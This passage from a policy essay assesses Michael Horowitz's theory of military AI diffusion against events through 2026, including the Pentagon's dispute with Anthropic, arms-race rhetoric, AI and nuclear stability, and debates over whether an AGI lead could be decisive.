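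Access to software has not been enough either. GenAI.mil gives military staff commercial models on a secure network. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's setup of the platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. This is one person's estimate, but a better model would not fix the problem the official described.

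Some of the obstacles Steckler describes are not organizational. Small drones cannot yet carry enough computing power for reliable autonomy. American manufacturers pay workers about ten times as much as Ukrainian manufacturers do, and the US government restricts the Chinese parts that keep Ukrainian drones cheap. These obstacles are closer to Ding and Dafoe's argument about civilian industry than to Horowitz's argument about bureaucracy. Steckler chose autonomous drones because they are among the hardest cases, and expects software alone to spread more easily.

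The American record includes some successes. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, received a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine's leaders also resisted cheap drones at first, but because they faced an enemy at the front, they cut the approval time for new uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a major war to push the United States in the same direction, but thinks it may then be too late to build the factories and retrain the force. He would keep some barriers, particularly testing, which protects soldiers from weapons that fail. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent.

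### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Horowitz also argued that governments can draw on companies more easily when the companies' technology has a civilian market. He knew that some companies would refuse military work, and named DeepMind as one that had. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a harder test of his argument, because Anthropic's model was already part of military systems.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On March 3 he formally declared Claude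 a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

The government argued that the military could not depend on a company that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views. At the same time, it was looking for ways to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

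The Pentagon made two designations against Anthropic under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California blocked one, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, with that designation still in force, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court probably would, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

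The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts to rule. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. Michael is a party to the dispute, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence of their quality. The speed of the change is better evidence for Horowitz's argument, because it shows that a government with several leading AI companies to choose from can quickly replace one that refuses.

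It could do so because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to supply it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations over their own Pentagon contracts, so employees can still make it harder for companies to cooperate. Civilian demand gives companies a reason to build what a military needs, but Horowitz's argument leaves out that a company with plenty of other customers can also afford to turn the military down. A country with only one leading AI company would have much less room to insist on its terms.

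## Arms races, speed and the value of being first

Governments push their companies and armed forces to move quickly on AI partly because they worry about rivals. The conclusion of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* describes this as a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to become safer makes others feel less safe and prompts them to respond. Horowitz expects this to happen whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states fear that a rival will get ahead in ways they can't soon copy, so they hurry to develop and deploy it. If it spreads quickly, they feel they have to move fast just to keep up. Governments also assume the worst about rivals' algorithms because progress in AI is harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier.

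Horowitz predicts that states will feel pressure whether AI spreads slowly or quickly, so that pressure is not evidence for either case. The speed of diffusion does affect how much a state gains by hurrying. When AI spreads slowly, the first state to field a system may keep its lead for years, which could make it worth taking risks with unfinished technology. When AI spreads quickly, a state can let others make the expensive mistakes and copy the results. But by Horowitz's own theory, it can't put off reorganizing its forces, because that takes much longer than copying software. Fast diffusion should therefore shift competition from inventing AI toward adopting it.

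States can also observe some kinds of AI more easily than others. Anyone can test a model that a company sells, but outsiders may learn little about a classified battle management system until someone uses it in a war. States will probably be most suspicious of their rivals' exclusively military AI, which is also the kind in which Horowitz expects a lead to last longest.

### The space race and the rivalry over steel

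When Horowitz wrote, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was calling for a national AI strategy like America's Cold War strategy for space technology. Horowitz thought the comparison was limited if military AI grew out of commercial technology. The space race was a contest between two governments to put a person on the moon. It also contributed to nuclear missiles and the satellites behind GPS, but neither government ran it mainly for economic gain.

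Horowitz preferred to compare AI with the industries of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, when France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States competed in steel, chemicals, petroleum and electricity. That rivalry involved many countries and companies, and there was no point at which one country won. Countries wanted the leading firms to be their own, but a country could come second in steel and still have a steel industry. So far, companies have driven the competition in AI, as they did in steel, but only the United States and China produce the leading models, so it is closer to a two-country contest than he expected.

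Horowitz thought the comparison with the space race was imprecise but could still help the United States. It could do so if it made the stakes clear enough to move the government to act and attract the attention of companies and the public. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has since adopted the comparison, calling on the country to win "just like we won the space race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites this line and also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than AI that does not fully follow human intentions.

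The law professors Arbel and Tokson think this language does harm because it makes ordinary safety rules look as if they help China and gives China a reason to speed up. In defending the comparison, Horowitz considered how it might motivate Americans but not how the Chinese government would interpret it.

### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military competition in AI is not an arms race by the usual definition. Scharre, director of studies at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, used criteria from the political scientist Michael Wallace. By these criteria, two rivals of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race when each raises military spending abnormally fast because of the other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent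 and as high as 25.

The United States and China are arguably rivals, but Scharre found that AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon's AI research and development came to $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and said the real contest was over which military could adopt the technology.

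AI's small share of the budget shows that it was not causing an overall surge in military spending, but not that AI spending was growing slowly, since a small program can double in a year and still be small. Scharre also leaves out private investment because most of it does not go into weapons. That was reasonable in 2021, but the Pentagon now builds some of its main systems on commercial models, so part of companies' spending on civilian AI also adds to military capability. His conclusion holds for the definition he chose, but it is a weaker guide to how hard the two countries are competing.

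Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a more accurate term than "arms race", and he sees two dangers in it. One is that war could become too fast for people to control. If one side automates its decisions to gain time, the other may have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both sides could end up with no advantage and less control over how a war escalates or ends. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no authority can impose a pause on two countries at war.

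The other danger is that militaries will skip necessary tests. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. This can happen even in a slow bureaucracy. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon can therefore be too slow to adopt AI, as Horowitz thinks it is, and still field particular systems too early.

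Scharre wanted the United States to improve its testing, show other countries that it was doing so, and stop talking about an arms race, because such talk encourages rivals to take shortcuts. This is his main practical disagreement with Horowitz's 2018 article. Scharre's case is stronger when the audience is a foreign military, which can't tell whether an American official is trying to motivate the Pentagon or announcing a plan.

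### Machine speed and nuclear weapons

Horowitz wrote in 2018 that algorithms could greatly increase the pace of fighting even if people still made the final decisions about lethal force. He left the effect on nuclear crises to later research, and examined it himself in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Strategic stability means that no state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

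Horowitz argued in the Texas National Security Review that speed alone is less of a risk than a commander letting an algorithm choose targets and assign weapons across a whole campaign, because an accident could then escalate before anyone understood it. An autonomous aircraft that reacts faster than a pilot, he said, is still carrying out a mission that people gave it.

Horowitz thinks the nuclear danger depends mainly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate, perhaps because its missile submarines are hard to find, can wait however fast the enemy moves. If it is unsure, it may fear that a rapid attack, even a conventional one, will kill its leaders or cut them off before they can give an order.

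Such a state has a reason to adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors report an attack, before any weapon lands. It might also authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which is called pre-delegation. These policies make retaliation more certain, but they leave less time, or fewer people, to catch a mistake.

The Soviet Union came close to such a mistake in 1983, when its early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The Soviets also built Perimeter, a system that, by most accounts, would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Neither system used AI, but Perimeter shows that fear of losing its leadership has pushed a state toward automation before.

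AI adds the risk that an officer in Petrov's position will trust a false warning because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. For example, people might treat a system that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

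Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most dangerous early on, when enthusiasm for a new system exceeds experience with it. Users may then trust it too little before they learn roughly what it can do. Better technology does not automatically help, because people soon stop relying on an algorithm that is no better than a coin flip but find it hard to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten. An early-warning algorithm is a difficult case because its developers have to train it on simulated attacks and its operators may never see a real one.

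Horowitz therefore worries more about North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, than about the United States. Russia is harder to classify because it inherited Perimeter and has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. He also suspects that autocrats, who often distrust their own officers, will be tempted to use AI to reduce the number of people involved in a launch.

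Horowitz presents this as a theory, since militaries have only begun to combine AI with nuclear systems. How alarming it is depends on which states feel secure. He acknowledged in the interview that Russia and China have worried for decades about an American first strike. If they doubt they could retaliate, the states tempted to adopt dangerous launch policies include two with some of the largest arsenals in the world.

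### Reasons for doubt and possible safeguards

Horowitz nevertheless thinks many predictions of AI-caused nuclear war assume that militaries will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders want to keep the final say in a crisis so that they can still back down, which they couldn't do if they handed the decision to a machine. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Faster detection of a missile launch could also give leaders more time to think.

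He also doubts that AI will soon make nuclear forces easy to find and destroy. An attacker would have to track a country's mobile missile launchers simultaneously, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Finding submarines would require a vast number of sensors and better batteries, as well as better algorithms.

These technical obstacles are more convincing than Horowitz's point about testing. The V-22 also went through testing, and the Pentagon has since cut the staff of its testing office. Promises of human control also rule out less than they seem to. As Horowitz points out, a state could keep a person in charge and still adopt launch on warning. That person would have minutes to decide and would depend on the machine's output.

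To reduce these risks, Horowitz proposes confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as sharing information or giving notice of military activity, that make an unintended war less likely, and they are usually less formal than arms control treaties. He suggests that states agree to keep a person in control of every nuclear launch. He also suggests an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid misunderstandings at sea. States would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that a malfunction would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

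Both ideas have serious limits, most of which Horowitz himself identifies. No government will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear systems, so nobody could verify a promise of human control. The states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have the most reason not to make that promise. Sharing information could reveal a military's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. The incidents agreement would work less well during a crisis, when an accident is most dangerous.

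Diplomacy has also lost support. About 60 countries endorsed the documents from each of the first two international summits on responsible military AI, in 2023 and 2024. Only 35 did so at the third, in Spain in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the work. Those countries could develop good practices for conventional forces, but they can't make nuclear commitments for the United States, China or Russia.

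Horowitz does not conclude from this that the United States should slow down. He said in the interview that the Pentagon had been too slow to expand proven uses of AI, and that it was time to "hit the accelerator" on some of them.

### Artificial general intelligence and a decisive lead

In 2018 Horowitz doubted that AI was a race with a finish line, but he allowed one possible exception: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle a broad range of problems instead of one constrained task. He wrote that being first to build it would matter only if it brought a clear reward that a fast follower could not get. For instance, the first state might lock in its economic or military leadership, so that others could not adopt the technology or would gain little from it. He thought this unlikely. He did not expect AGI to arrive in a single step, or one country to get far enough ahead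 to secure its position before others caught up.

For the exception to apply, the leader would need enough time to turn better AI into economic or military power, and enough power to stop its rivals from recovering. Its rivals would also have to fail to steal the technology or sabotage the project in the meantime.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain how a state might get that far ahead. Schmidt is the former Google executive whose comparison with the space race Horowitz had questioned. In the paper's scenario, an AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and 10,000 copies of it work together to design their successors. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The leading state might then keep its advantage for years or indefinitely. It could also develop weapons that undermine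 nuclear deterrence, such as a system for locating every submarine.

Others think a small lead could be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In 2026 Anthropic, which would itself benefit from weaker Chinese competition, argued that tighter export controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. It called such a lead "enormously advantageous".

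The most common reply is that AI leads do not last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release alone showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that the United States did not gain a durable lead despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracting $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, and that companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models.

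This evidence supports Horowitz's view of AI as it has developed so far, but it doesn't resolve the argument about automated research. If progress became ten times faster, a rival four months behind would be missing advances that would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace. A company could also keep its best model to itself, which would prevent distillation and leave theft as the main shortcut for rivals. Arbel and Tokson's stronger objection is that automated research would run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are right, followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Nobody has observed a fully automated research process for long enough to know whether they are.

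Even a large technical lead might not produce military dominance. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of months means little on the battlefield. This argument is close to Horowitz's own theory, but it assumes that people still do most of the reorganizing. An AI that could design forces, write doctrine and train staff might shorten the delay. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) likewise leaves open the possibility that AGI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, will let a leader make its advantage permanent.

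Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no state could rely on AGI to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the United States' nuclear monopoly after 1945 lasted only four years.

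However, a state can act on the belief that a decisive lead is possible even if that belief is wrong. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect governments to sabotage a rival's project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, if they think the project is about to succeed. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will affect stability whether or not they are correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not yet appear committed to racing to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it into doing so. The security dilemma Horowitz describes could therefore produce a dangerous race to AGI even if he is right that nobody can win it.
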